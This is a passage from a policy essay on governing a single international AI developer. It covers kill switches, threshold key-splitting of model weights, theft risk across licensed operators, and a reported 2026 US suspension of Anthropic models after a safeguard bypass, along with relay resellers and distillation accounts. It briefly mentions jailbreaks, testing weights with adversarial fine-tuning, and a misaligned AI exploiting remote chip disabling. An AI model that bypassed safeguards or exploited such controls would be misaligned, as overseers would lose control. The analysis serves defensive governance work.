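*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) considers how to restrain a hypothetical AI project run by the US government. A board of technical experts would have legal power to approve or refuse new training runs and wider permissions for AI systems. Technical staff as well as leaders could order an emergency pause. One team would estimate the risk of catastrophe and others would manage it, so that nobody assessed their own work. An employee with a safety concern could stay anonymous by having a representative argue the case, and the project would have to resolve the complaint as well as record it. The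 project would also have written plans for theft of the weights and for an attempt by insiders to seize power.

Hastings-Woodhouse also wants warnings to reach leaders quickly, and cites CRITIC, an American system for urgent intelligence. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time critical reports took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one.

Congress would give the board its authority, and American law would protect whistleblowers. But an international developer would probably be immune from national courts, so an employee it dismissed for reporting a theft might have nowhere to sue. The treaty would have to create the board, the protections and a tribunal to enforce them.

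#### Joint authorisation

The developer could also prevent any one person or state from taking some actions alone. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) describes "multiparty control", in which AI chips start a large job only after several parties have approved it with digital signatures. The paper compares this to the locks on nuclear weapons that need more than one authorised person to open. It calls the idea speculative and suggests that only extreme risks might justify it.

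Joint approval would be too slow for ordinary requests. It suits rare decisions, such as copying the weights to a new building, starting a training run, or giving the developer's own staff 10,000 agents. Even then, a state with a veto could hold up a harmless job until it got something it wanted. Requiring only three signatures out of five would make this harder. Signatories would also need to know enough about a job to judge it, but Sastry and colleagues warn that some of the details may be sensitive.

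#### The host state

A government could use its police or soldiers to seize a data centre on its territory. "Intelsat for AGI", a plan from Forethought, would put half the project's computing in the United States and half in other founding countries. The leaders of all nine founding countries would have access to kill switches for the data centres. Forethought proposes the US share partly to persuade the United States to join, and the kill switches to stop it from taking full control once the project has built AGI.

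Spreading the data centres would not keep the weights from the United States, because each site that serves the model needs them. But if the United States seized its half, the other founders would still have a working model and half the chips, which might make the seizure pointless. Belfield lists lower efficiency, weaker security and harder inspection as drawbacks of spreading a project across several countries. In one experiment, training a small model across separate sites took 1.7 to 2.3 times as long. Distance hinders serving users less than it hinders training, since each site can run its own complete copy of the model, though this leaves more copies to guard.

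Forethought doesn't specify whether one founder could use the kill switch alone. If any of the nine founders could use it alone, and each had an independent 5% chance a year of doing so by mistake or in a quarrel, the chance of at least one needless shutdown would be about 37% a year. Requiring three founders to agree would cut this to under 1%, but would slow the response to a real seizure. Intruders might also use the switch. Sastry and colleagues warn that hostile people, or a misaligned AI system, could exploit any mechanism for disabling chips remotely.

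A host that planned a seizure could cut the cable before anyone sent the signal. Chips that stop unless they keep receiving permission would be safer. Sastry and colleagues describe chips that slow down or stop working if a regulator doesn't periodically renew their digital licence. Cutting the cable would then shut the data centre down. The host could still copy the weights to ordinary chips elsewhere, if it had enough of them and could get the file out in time.

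### Splitting the key among nine founders

Forethought's plan would also, if technically feasible, encrypt the weights and give each founder a part, so that decrypting them would require the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, or six of the nine. Its draft treaty covers the division of computing but not the split weights or the kill switches, so a reluctant government could drop either without breaching the treaty.

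The simplest version of the scheme encrypts the weights so that only someone with the key can read them, then splits the key, a long random number that is still much shorter than the weights. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published the standard method for splitting it, called threshold secret sharing, in 1979, and the mathematics is reliable.

Suppose a key is split among three founders so that any two can recover it. If the key is 12, each founder could receive one of the points (1, 17), (2, 22) and (3, 27), which lie on the line y = 12 + 5x. Any two founders can draw the line through their points and see that it crosses the vertical axis at 12. A single founder has only one point, and lines through it can cross the axis anywhere.

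With six of nine, the line becomes a curve with five random coefficients:

y = key + a₁x + a₂x² + a₃x³ + a₄x⁴ + a₅x⁵

Each founder gets one point on it. Six points determine the curve and therefore the key, but five points fit some curve for every possible key, so five founders who pool their parts learn nothing. (Real systems use a form of arithmetic in which numbers wrap around at a large prime, so that the size of a part gives no hint.)

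Unlocking the weights requires the parts held by any six of the nine founders. Of the 84 possible groups of six, 28 exclude the United States, so it could neither unlock the weights alone nor stop the others from doing so. This limits its power more tightly than the plan's voting rules do. The Five Eyes countries hold five parts and would need one of the four chipmaking countries to join them. Those four, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, could together keep the weights locked. If any four founders lost their parts, nobody could recover the stored model.

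The split protects very well against outside thieves, who would need six parts. If each part has an independent 2% chance of being stolen in a given year, the chance that six or more are stolen that year is about one in 200 million.

#### Stored weights and working weights

Those odds apply only while the file is locked. A chip cannot calculate with scrambled numbers, so once six founders have unlocked the model, the machines that serve it hold the unscrambled weights in memory. A host state that wanted the weights could seize a data centre while it was answering questions, and splitting the key into nine parts would not prevent this.

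The weights also exist unencrypted during training. The founders would have to trust that nobody kept a copy from that stage, and that whoever made the key destroyed the original.

Splitting the key is therefore useful for backups, retired models, copies in transit, and new models that are finished but not yet deployed. It could stop one government from launching a new model by itself. It would do much less against the danger Forethought describes, in which a state takes over the data centres after the project has built AGI, because the system will probably already be running.

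Sealed hardware could narrow the gap. The founders would release the key only to a secure enclave of the kind described for audits, so the weights would remain hidden from the people who run the building. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) reports that Microsoft is working with OpenAI, and Amazon with Anthropic, to bring such protection to ordinary AI services. But the industry has no common standard for proving that different makers' enclaves are secure and working as intended, and demonstrations are still well short of working products. Tse and colleagues found that nobody had yet demonstrated encrypted weights with keys managed on the chips at the scale of a leading model. A host state would also possess the hardware and could spend months trying to break into it.

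### Copies for licensed operators

A licensed operator is a company or public agency in a member state that holds a copy of the weights and serves users there. Belfield describes this arrangement as an alternative to a central API, as do Sastry and colleagues. The operator could also fine-tune the model for local purposes.

Belfield gives speed and efficiency as reasons to run the model in several countries. The gain in speed is small for most users. A signal in an optical fibre travels about 200,000 kilometres a second, so the round trip to a data centre 10,000 kilometres away takes about a tenth of a second, while a long answer may take many seconds to generate. An agent that consults a local database 1,000 times in a row would lose 100 seconds, and a robot might need responses without even a single such delay. But the developer could solve this by opening its own data centre nearby.

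States would want licensed operators mainly for control. Patient records could stay in the country, and a foreign official could not read users' questions. The operator could adapt the model without asking the developer to approve each set of training examples. A state might also want the operator to have an ordinary copy of the model because the developer could not switch it off, though the developer might refuse for the same reason.

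Belfield compares the arrangement to a central plant that enriches uranium and sends fuel to power stations under international inspection. Inspectors would similarly check that operators did not copy the model or fine-tune it to give it dangerous abilities. The comparison fails in an important way, because inspectors can detect missing uranium by weighing what is left, but copying a model file leaves the original unchanged.

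Reactor fuel is also much less enriched than uranium for a bomb, and a developer could imitate this by sending operators a variant of the model instead of the original, an option Sastry and colleagues mention. A health ministry's operator doesn't need a model that can attack power grids, so the developer could give it a weaker model or one trained for medicine. This would reduce the damage from a theft that inspection failed to prevent.

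#### What an operator would have to protect

An operator with the full model would need the same security as the developer, because thieves would get the same file from either. Belfield uses five security levels from the research organisation RAND, the top two of which are meant to stop determined states. In September 2024 no AI company met even the third, which is meant to stop criminal gangs and disloyal staff. Reaching the higher levels would require intrusive background checks, windowless rooms and a ban on personal devices. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* cites an estimate that protection against the most capable states could take many years to build. Sastry and colleagues call the secure transfer of weights to operators "an extremely challenging problem".

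A licence could also require technical protections. The operator would run the model only in sealed hardware, and the chips would need regular permission to keep running. The developer could check where the chips were by sending them a coded message and timing the reply, since a reply from the wrong country would take longer. Belfield also suggests operators could buy the developer's previous generation of chips, but older chips may lack these features.

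Limiting the speed of the operator's outgoing connection would also make the weights harder to steal. A model with 2 trillion weights, stored at one byte each, fills 2 terabytes. An operator that generates a million tokens a second, at about four bytes each, sends out only 4 megabytes a second. If inspectors limited the connection to that speed, a thief who hid the weights in 1% of the traffic would need about 19 months to get them all out, by which time the developer might have a better model. But an employee could carry them out on a disk in an afternoon, so the building would still need guards and searches.

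#### The chance of theft at ten sites

If ten sites hold the weights, and each independently has a 2% chance of having them stolen in any year, the chance that all ten keep their copies safe for a year is 0.98^10, or about 82%. That leaves about an 18% chance of at least one theft.

| Sites | Chance of a theft in one year | Chance in five years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 10% |
| 3 | 6% | 26% |
| 10 | 18% | 64% |
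| 50 | 64% | 99% |

To bring the combined risk of ten sites back to 2% a year, each would have to cut its risk to about 0.2%, a tenth of the risk at a developer that held the only copy.

The sites would probably use the same chips and software, so one flaw could open all of them. If half of each site's 2% risk came from such a shared flaw, the chance of at least one theft would be about 10%, rather than the 18% expected if the sites were independent, because thefts would tend to happen together. That chance matters more than the number of thefts, since one stolen copy does nearly as much harm as ten. Shared flaws would also make thefts harder to contain, because closing one site would not protect the rest.

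The 2% estimate is a bigger worry. If it were right for every site, the combined risk for ten sites could not exceed 20%, however the thefts were related. But thieves look for the weakest site, and the tenth operator will probably be less experienced than the first. If nine sites had a 2% risk and one had 15%, the combined risk would be about 29%, assuming the thefts were independent. The figures also leave out the risk that a government orders its own operator to hand over the copy. A state on bad terms with the developer might be quite likely to do that, and site guards would not stop it.

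These numbers are a reason to have very few operators, at least for the newest model. A state's wish to keep its data at home may justify a site in its territory run by the developer's staff. Such a site adds a place to attack but does not put the copy of the weights under local control.

### China's proposed line between a service and a copy

In October 2026 China proposed export controls that distinguish between using a model and holding it. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft covers deploying models abroad if they contain restricted technology, but not access through APIs, websites or apps. A Brazilian company could send questions to a restricted model in China without an export licence, but putting the same model on servers in Brazil would come under the controls. Public consultation closed on 15 November. Until China issues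 final rules, exporters must register certain transfers in advance.

According to *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (Rong, 2026), a Chinese magazine article, a model would count as restricted if it took at least 10^26 operations to train, had at least 2 trillion weights, or ranked among the world's ten most capable. Technology that is already public would be exempt, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which ranks in the top ten but whose weights anyone can download. Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 would be restricted because it is closed and has more than 2 trillion weights.

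A government can't recall published weights, so requiring a licence for them would achieve nothing. This is why a guarded copy is controlled more strictly than one that is free to everybody. New releases get more attention. In October an account affiliated with Chinese state television announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration to release models openly and license them overseas (ChinaTechNews, *China won't stop its AI from going global*, 2026).

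The draft also promises simpler licensing for Chinese companies that run their own computing centres abroad. A sole developer could likewise apply lighter rules to weights held at its own foreign sites than to weights transferred to local operators. The abandoned American AI Diffusion Rule also put special limits on closed weights abroad, so two rival governments have each treated a copy of the weights as more dangerous than remote access to the model. Both were protecting a national advantage, however, and an international developer would have to justify the distinction to the states facing the stricter rules.

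### Publishing the weights

Sastry and colleagues suggest that the developer could publish a model's weights once the risks appear low enough, perhaps after more capable models have surpassed it. But a surpassed model is not necessarily low-risk. If it can help someone make a virus more dangerous, it can still do so after its successor comes out.

Whether an old model's weights are safe to publish depends on whether outside models have caught up with it, or defenders have used its successor to repair the software flaws it could find. Tse and colleagues include the second possibility in their framework, which weighs a model's dangers against society's ability to withstand them. Cyber abilities may therefore become safe to publish within a few years, while biological ones may not, because defenders can't protect people from a virus by sending out an update, as they can with software.

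*Beyond the Binary* calls for credible evidence that people can manage the risks before a developer publishes a model. It found no common standard for judging this, so one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous. A sole developer would at least apply a single standard to the strongest models, but if it set the standard badly, no rival would show that a different one worked better.

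#### Testing the version an attacker would make

For a hosted model, the developer can test the system as users will meet it, with its filters and monitoring. Before publishing the weights, it has to test the most dangerous version a skilled team could make from them. Tse and colleagues recommend that testers attack the model with methods such as fine-tuning it, editing its weights and merging it with other models. They then sort models by the risk that remains.

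| Zone | Risk, including from altered versions | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Broadly acceptable | Publish the weights, with documentation |
| Yellow | Tolerable only with further safeguards | Release in stages, admit vetted users only, or offer an API while testing continues |
| Red | Unacceptable | Suspend the release |

Safeguards added after training gave little protection in these tests. Some methods try to make a model "unlearn" dangerous knowledge, but researchers have restored it by fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples. Removing dangerous material from the training data works much better. Models trained without it are far more resistant to later attempts to teach it, and they do no worse on unrelated tasks. The protection is still incomplete, because a user can paste the missing information into a question or let the model look it up.

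A developer that wants to publish model weights should plan for this before training starts. It could train one model on all its data and keep those weights private, then train a second without the dangerous virology data for eventual release. This would require a second training run, but would give outsiders something better than an old model that still refuses dangerous requests.

Z.AI, which helped write the framework, released its GLM-5.3 model in stages in August 2026. Vetted security partners tested it first, and then more users got access, including through an API. The company published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations, and it could have stopped at any earlier stage. Because small increases in risk add up, Tse and colleagues also recommend regular reviews of the whole series of releases.

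#### After publication

Once the weights are public, the developer can forbid harmful uses but can hardly enforce the ban. *Beyond the Binary* cites allegations that Meta's models were used for Chinese military purposes despite licence terms that prohibited this. *Beyond Training* (2026) explains that when a model runs on a private computer, there is no shared system to monitor. Some networks also split a single request among computers in several countries, so no one country's regulator can see or stop the whole job.

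Publication could also weaken the treaty's limit on training. Suppose the limit is 10^24 operations, as in the MAGIC plan, and the developer publishes a model that took 10^27 to train. If the treaty counts only new training, any company could legally add almost 10^24 operations and end up with a model far beyond anything it could have built from scratch. If the treaty counts the original training as well, even a hospital that fine-tunes the published model for its nurses would break the law. The treaty could set a separate, much lower limit for further training of published models, but inspectors would find it hard to enforce, because a small training run needs few chips and looks much like ordinary computing.

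## Suspending access and guaranteeing supply

A developer can withdraw a hosted model within hours, which makes hosting safer but also makes the service hard to rely on. For example, a hospital that uses a model to read scans can put fewer radiologists on the night shift, but a suspension could then harm patients. If the hospital keeps the extra radiologists in case of a suspension, it loses most of the saving.

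The best evidence on the conflict between suspending access and guaranteeing supply comes from June 2026, when the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw its two strongest models. Anthropic was one company among several, so its customers could turn to rivals, but a sole developer's customers would have no rivals to turn to.

### Eighteen days in June

Europe lost access to Anthropic's restricted models soon after gaining it. The organisations that joined Project Glasswing on 2 June came from countries including France, Germany, Italy and Sweden, according to press reports quoted in Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries*. Accounts differ on the extent of this access. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey write that the EU's cybersecurity agency and NATO received Mythos 5, but Anthropic had announced access only to the earlier Mythos Preview. Chatham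 House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) describes an offer made to the EU after weeks of negotiation, which the American order superseded within days.

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share the same weights but have different filters, on 9 June. Two days later Amazon told officials that it had found a way round the safeguards, and at least five other companies called the administration. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that officials spent hours on Friday 12 June trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. According to a source at the company, officials called at 1 p.m. and gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a threat they did not explain.

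The formal order, signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, arrived at 5:21 p.m. It barred all foreign nationals from both models, wherever they lived and even if they worked for Anthropic, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models off for everyone. Fable users lost access by about 10 p.m. Anthropic's older models kept working.

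Al Carns, a British member of parliament, said that hospitals, companies and researchers in Britain had suddenly lost access to Fable 5 (Nolan, 2026, *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble*). Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026) reports that the order also cut off some analysts at the US National Security Agency from Mythos 5, though the agency may have kept earlier versions.

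On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of American organisations, along with their foreign staff and Anthropic's own. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Fable 5 stayed offline, although it had the stronger safeguards. This made some sense, because officials could examine a short list of Mythos users but not the hundreds of millions of people who could use Fable.

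Lutnick lifted the order on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back the next day. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for and fix security risks, work with the government on protocols for future models, and report malicious activity, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). Lutnick said he could reimpose the restrictions if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed. Anthropic was still working with the government to restore Mythos 5 to its international partners.

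### Was the order justified?

Lutnick wrote that military intelligence agencies in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to the Reuters account in Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Officials had some grounds for this fear. Tom's Hardware reported that unauthorised outsiders had already reached the restricted Mythos model in April. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites a person familiar with the matter who said the White House also suspected a China-linked group of gaining access. The warning about Fable came from Amazon, which had a financial reason to keep quiet because it had invested billions in Anthropic.

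The administration also blamed Anthropic's attitude. Presidential adviser David Sacks said that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had dismissed the bypass as minor and refused to fix it. NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act* quotes a White House official calling the order "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us".

Anthropic replied that the government had given it only verbal evidence, and that the technique amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. Amazon's report included one demonstration of an attack, which every other model Anthropic tested could also produce, including its small Haiku 4.5. A company spokesperson told Albergotti that the White House had not raised Chinese access in talks about the order. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift the order.

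The legal basis was also new. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) finds public evidence for the worry about foreign military intelligence, but no precedent for a licence requirement that covers every foreigner worldwide. The Commerce Department had advised companies three times between 2009 and 2014 that remote use of software was not an export. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. According to S&P Global (2026), the department's export-control chief, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress in July that other departments had not reviewed the order and did not have to. He said it rested on the government's own assessment of the risk and "wasn't based on a phone call".

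The decision to suspend Fable 5 should be judged mainly by what officials knew at the time, and on the first evening they could not be sure that the bypass was narrow. If a suspension does users 1 unit of harm a day and a broad bypass would do 100, suspending the model is worthwhile when the chance that the bypass is broad exceeds 1%. If testing later cuts that chance to 0.1%, each further day of suspension does ten times as much harm as it is expected to prevent. A weekend's suspension was therefore defensible, but eighteen days was much harder to justify, unless the government had evidence that it has not published.

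### How other governments responded

Allied governments had to negotiate with Washington for a service they bought from a company. Britain asked for an exemption and was told there was "zero chance", according to The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026). EU officials held talks with the White House. Newman's *EU calls for cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the EU's digital chief, said Europe was an economic opportunity and not a security risk.

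Many politicians concluded that their countries needed their own models. Former French prime minister Édouard Philippe compared AI to electricity and warned that whoever controls such infrastructure can shut it off. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, wanted the EU to pool computing with Britain, Canada, Australia and Singapore. Sandra Wachter, an Oxford professor, doubted that Europe should join an expensive race for a few percentage points of performance and suggested smaller, more efficient models.

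A sole developer's member states could react in the same way. A single suspension they think unfair might persuade several of them at once that keeping the training limit is too dangerous.

### Fragmentation, exclusion and capture

RUSI fears fragmentation, exclusion and capture when governments treat access to AI as a matter of national security. Fragmentation has already begun, since each company sets its own tiers, governments claim access in different ways, and nobody has agreed on what a "trusted partner" is. Exclusion leaves countries outside the United States dependent on decisions in Washington, which pushes them towards their own models or Chinese ones that anyone can download. Capture means that a government shapes what a company offers. Companies are vulnerable to this because each negotiates alone, and one that the government has just labelled a security risk can hardly refuse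 a nominally voluntary request.

A sole developer could end most of the fragmentation by applying one published set of rules. But exclusion would do more harm, because excluded countries could legally turn only to much weaker models. The developer would also be vulnerable to capture by the state that hosts its computers or funds most of its budget. RUSI thinks shared standards would help companies resist pressure from governments. A treaty could give the developer firmer support by making it a breach for any member to request a suspension outside the agreed procedure.

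### Does part-ownership guarantee access?

Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey, writing for the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University, conclude that a mid-sized country can't secure its access to foreign AI by being a good customer. Adopting foreign AI makes the country dependent on the state that controls the supplier, but holding back may leave it behind economically and militarily. They propose that such countries pool their chips, energy, researchers and data to build models together. Members would have guaranteed access to the partnership's own models and influence over how those models were trained and controlled.

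Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey acknowledge that the plan has practical problems. Europe has about a tenth as much working AI computing capacity as the United States, and nobody has yet shown that the newest methods of training a model across several sites work at the scale of the largest models. A treaty with a sole developer would also rule out any rival partnership above the training limit, so states that wanted the security of ownership would have to own part of the developer.

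A share in the developer protects access only if it comes with enough votes to stop a suspension, or with control of a data centre that runs the model. Turkey had a stake in the F-35 programme and still lost its aircraft. In Forethought's "Intelsat for AGI" plan, the four chipmaking founders could together block a major decision, but a state with 0.2% of the shares could not. Part-ownership could therefore reassure a few large members, while the others would need a guarantee that doesn't depend on their votes.

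### The IAEA's uranium bank

Countries with nuclear power stations similarly worry that a supplier could refuse to sell them fuel for political reasons. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations body that promotes and inspects civilian nuclear energy, keeps a reserve of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan for this case. The reserve opened in October 2019 and holds 90 tonnes of uranium hexafluoride, enough to make reactor fuel that could power a large city for three years. The IAEA owns the stock and describes it as a last resort that must not distort the commercial market.

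A state can buy from the bank only if it meets IAEA criteria:

- exceptional circumstances have disrupted the supply to a nuclear power plant
- the state can't get the fuel from the market, another state or any other source
- the IAEA's latest report on the state found no diversion of declared nuclear material
- the IAEA's Board of Governors is not considering any problem with inspections there
- the state has a full inspection agreement that will cover the new fuel

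The Board approved these criteria in advance, and the agency's Director General decides whether a request meets them. Governments therefore don't vote on each request, which protects an unpopular state that has kept the rules. But the Board can disqualify a state merely by having a problem under consideration. A treaty on AI should require a finding against the state before it is disqualified, or at least set a deadline for reaching one.

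Before fuel leaves the IAEA's fuel bank, the buyer pays the full cost of replacing it. The buyer can use the fuel only in a power reactor and can't enrich it further or pass it on without the IAEA's agreement. The IAEA still lists the full 90 tonnes and mentions no release, so no state seems to have drawn on the bank. That could mean the bank deters suppliers from cutting anyone off, or just that the market has worked, but either way nobody knows how well the bank would perform in a crisis.

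#### Why a model service can't be stockpiled

A reactor can run for months on the fuel already inside it, which gives its operator time to apply to a fuel bank. A hosted model produces each answer on request, so a user who loses access has nothing in reserve. The only way to create a reserve is to store the weights, and chips to run them, somewhere the developer can't switch them off. But whoever holds that reserve has a full copy of the model and could misuse it indefinitely, because weights aren't used up as fuel is.

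The uranium bank is also a backup for a market with many suppliers. If there were only one AI developer, its reserve would have to protect users from the developer itself as well as from outside events.

A closer match is another nuclear scheme, a British-led proposal approved by the IAEA, under which commercial uranium enrichment contracts would not be interrupted. The state hosting the AI developer could similarly promise in the treaty not to interrupt service to other countries. This promise needs no stockpile, but it depends on the host's willingness to keep it.

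#### A smaller reserve

The developer could still keep a less dangerous model in reserve. During the June order, Anthropic's customers could use Opus 4.8, which was probably good enough for much of their work. A sole developer could place an older model at two or three sites in different countries, under an operator that takes instructions from an independent board. A thief would gain less from stealing this model than from stealing the newest one, and each host state could shut only the site on its own territory.

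The service would need little computing capacity if it were limited to essential users. Suppose hospitals, emergency services and utilities use 2% of the 1,000 trillion tokens that member states share each month. If the older model needs a tenth as much computing per token, serving them would take 0.2% of the members' capacity. Building enough for busy hours, with demand at three times the average, would raise this to 0.6%. The sites could run interruptible jobs the rest of the time, which would also show that the sites work.

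Some tasks do allow a true stockpile, such as those that the rural clinics' small model does on a phone.

### A fair procedure for suspension

Six days after the order, two Democratic and two Republican members of the House of Representatives sent Lutnick a list of questions. In Members of Congress' *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), they asked when officials had first raised their concerns, whether Anthropic had seen the evidence and had a chance to fix the problem, what would end the restrictions, and who would decide. A sole developer should be able to answer all of these before it suspends anyone. A first draft of its rules might read:

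1. **Grounds.** The developer publishes every reason for which it may restrict access, and may not act for any other.
2. **Notice.** It gives the user written reasons and evidence 30 days in advance, and a chance to put the problem right.
3. **Proportion.** It chooses the mildest restriction that removes the danger.
4. **Emergencies.** A duty officer may skip the notice period and restrict access for 72 hours. After that the restriction lapses unless an independent technical board renews it, for up to 14 days at a time, on written evidence.
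5. **Appeal.** Anyone who loses access may appeal to a panel that neither the developer nor any member government controls. The panel rules within 14 days.
6. **Continuity.** Hospitals, emergency services and utilities keep at least the reserve service throughout.

Under the fourth rule, the June order would have lapsed on the evening of Monday 15 June unless officials had persuaded the board to renew it. Anthropic's technical staff met officials in Washington that day, so both sides could have presented their evidence by then.

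#### Choosing the mildest restriction

| Problem | Restriction to try first | What continues |
|---|---|---|
| One account seems to be misusing the model | Suspend the account | Access for the rest of the organisation |
| A firm fails a security check | Move it to the general tier | Ordinary use, with all safeguards on |
| Someone finds a narrow way round a filter | Tighten the filter | All other uses; a weaker model answers blocked requests |
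| Someone finds a way round most filters | Replace the public model with the previous one | Ordinary use, and the new model for vetted users whom the flaw doesn't affect |
| A state breaks the training limit | Reduce the government's quota and its trusted access in stages | Hospitals, schools and the general tier |

The developer needs a way to judge how serious each flaw in its safeguards is. Anthropic and several partners, including Amazon, are drafting a scale that scores a jailbreak on four points: how far it takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easily people can find it. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score low on the first two. It might score high on the third, because a plain request was enough. A simple average could therefore make a harmless bypass look moderately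 serious. The developer should first ask whether the jailbreak gives users anything new, and use the other scores only if it does.

The developer also has to build controls for restricting specific groups of users before it needs to use them. Anthropic lacked such controls in June, so Lutnick's partial ban became a total one. A sole developer that already knows each trusted user's organisation, country and purpose could restrict a small group without affecting anyone else's access.

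#### Where the rules would come under strain

Advance notice would help an attacker complete the attack, so the developer would have to use the emergency rule for suspected misuse and give its reasons afterwards. It should still record the time and content of every contact. In June the government and Anthropic disagreed about whether the company's leaders had been hard to reach. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* quotes a government claim that Amodei was away at a wellness retreat, and a denial from a source close to the company, who said its executives had responded within 15 minutes.

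Some of the evidence for suspending a user will come from spies, and a government won't show it to a foreign user. The appeal panel could appoint a lawyer with security clearance to see the evidence and argue the user's side. If the government won't show it to the lawyer either, the panel should disregard it. This would occasionally restore access to someone dangerous, but without this rule any member could have a rival suspended by citing evidence that nobody else may examine.

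Exempting hospitals from suspension would weaken the treaty's penalties, because a government that breaks the training limit might fear losing its hospitals' access more than its own. The government could also try to run its projects through hospital accounts, which the developer can limit by holding each hospital to its usual volume and kinds of request. The developer has to accept the weaker penalties. Patients have no say in whether their government trains an illegal model, and hospitals would be wise not to depend on a service they could lose because their government did.

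None of these rules would bind a host government that ordered the developer's staff to stop, as Lutnick ordered Anthropic. The treaty would need to exempt the developer's services from national export controls and its staff from nationality rules. Otherwise, an order like the one in June would lock most of an international workforce out of the model, including engineers who might be needed to fix the flaw.

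## Checking that the tiers hold and the benefits arrive

A developer can suspend a user fairly only if it knows who the user is, and in 2026 the companies selling AI models often did not. Access leaks when someone gets a tier's capabilities without passing its checks. The evidence on leaks comes from commercial models in a competitive market. A sole developer would probably face more attempts to get around its checks, because the people it refused would have no other supplier.

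### Stolen logins and the Mythos leak

Criminals already trade in AI accounts. IT之家's *黑客在暗网兜售AI模型访问权限，最低价仅有正版3%* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Financial Times report, says Google's threat researchers found access to models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on sale at discounts of up to 97%, which would cut a $200 monthly subscription to $6. Some sellers promise a free replacement login if the developer closes the first account, so closing it may barely interrupt the buyer's access.

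A stolen login usually shows up as a sudden rise in use. John Hultquist, chief analyst of Google's team, warned that companies may overlook the rise because they have only just adopted AI and don't yet know how much they need. A sole developer's customers would have the same problem in their first year. The developer could ask each organisation to estimate its use, then alert the organisation when its use goes well above the estimate.

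At least one restricted programme has had unauthorised users. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that a handful of people in a private online chat reached Claude Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it. One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group combined that person's access with leaked information about Anthropic's past practices and guessed where the model was. They were still using it two weeks later, though reportedly not for cyberattacks. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that Anthropic was investigating and had seen no sign that the activity went beyond the contractor's systems.

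Vetting the Glasswing members more strictly would not have stopped this leak, because it came through one of Anthropic's own suppliers. Filters would not have caught it either if the group's requests were harmless. Anthropic might have caught it by checking who was using the contractor's systems against a list of authorized users. No similar report seems to have emerged about OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, which admitted far more people. That is weak evidence of safety, since the public learned of the Mythos leak only because someone told a journalist.

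### Resale through relay servers

Resale probably involves many more people than theft. American companies don't offer their models in China, but *Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence* (Feldman, 2026) describes about six tenants of a Beijing office building who spend their days selling access to Claude and ChatGPT. They take payment in yuan and forward each request through accounts registered abroad, so the developer sees the reseller's server instead of the customer.

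These resellers, known as transfer stations, can charge as little as 10% of the official price. Qian explains in *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* that some divide one $200 subscription among several users or open accounts in bulk to collect free credit. Others secretly send requests to a cheaper model. Researchers who audited 17 such services found that access sold as Google's Gemini 2.5 scored 37% on a medical test, compared with 84% for the real model. A clinic that bought access this way might be worse off than one with no AI. Resellers can also keep and sell their customers' conversations, though nobody has verified how many do.

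Markovic (2026), in *80,000 relay servers help users in China*, reports that the security firm Team Cymru confirmed 10,867 relays from eight days of scanning, and that the total later passed 80,000. The first 10,867 relays used 457 networks, and no hosting provider had more than about 11% of them, so blocking one provider would achieve little. Seventeen relays sent Anthropic 58 times as much data as they received from it, which could mean large-scale automated querying. Team Cymru couldn't read the requests, so it couldn't tell what people used the relays for.

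The developer can read the requests, but misuse may not be visible in any single account. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges for training their own models. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer might reach through ordinary use. Anthropic saw the pattern when it compared accounts and found shared payment methods, synchronised timing and repetitive prompts. One reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the laboratories' requests with those of unrelated customers.

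Much of this market serves people who would qualify for a general tier, such as the students, professors and hobbyists among Qian's examples. If a sole developer opened its general tier on equal terms in every state that kept to the training limit, most of these people would have little reason to use a reseller, and the remaining resale would be easier to investigate.

The developer could also buy access from resellers. If its staff sent a unique phrase through a reseller's relay, searching the developer's logs for that phrase would reveal the account behind the relay. If a trusted-tier login sells for a few dollars and the buyer has checked that it reaches the real model, the low price suggests that stolen logins are plentiful.

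### Firms with unvetted clients

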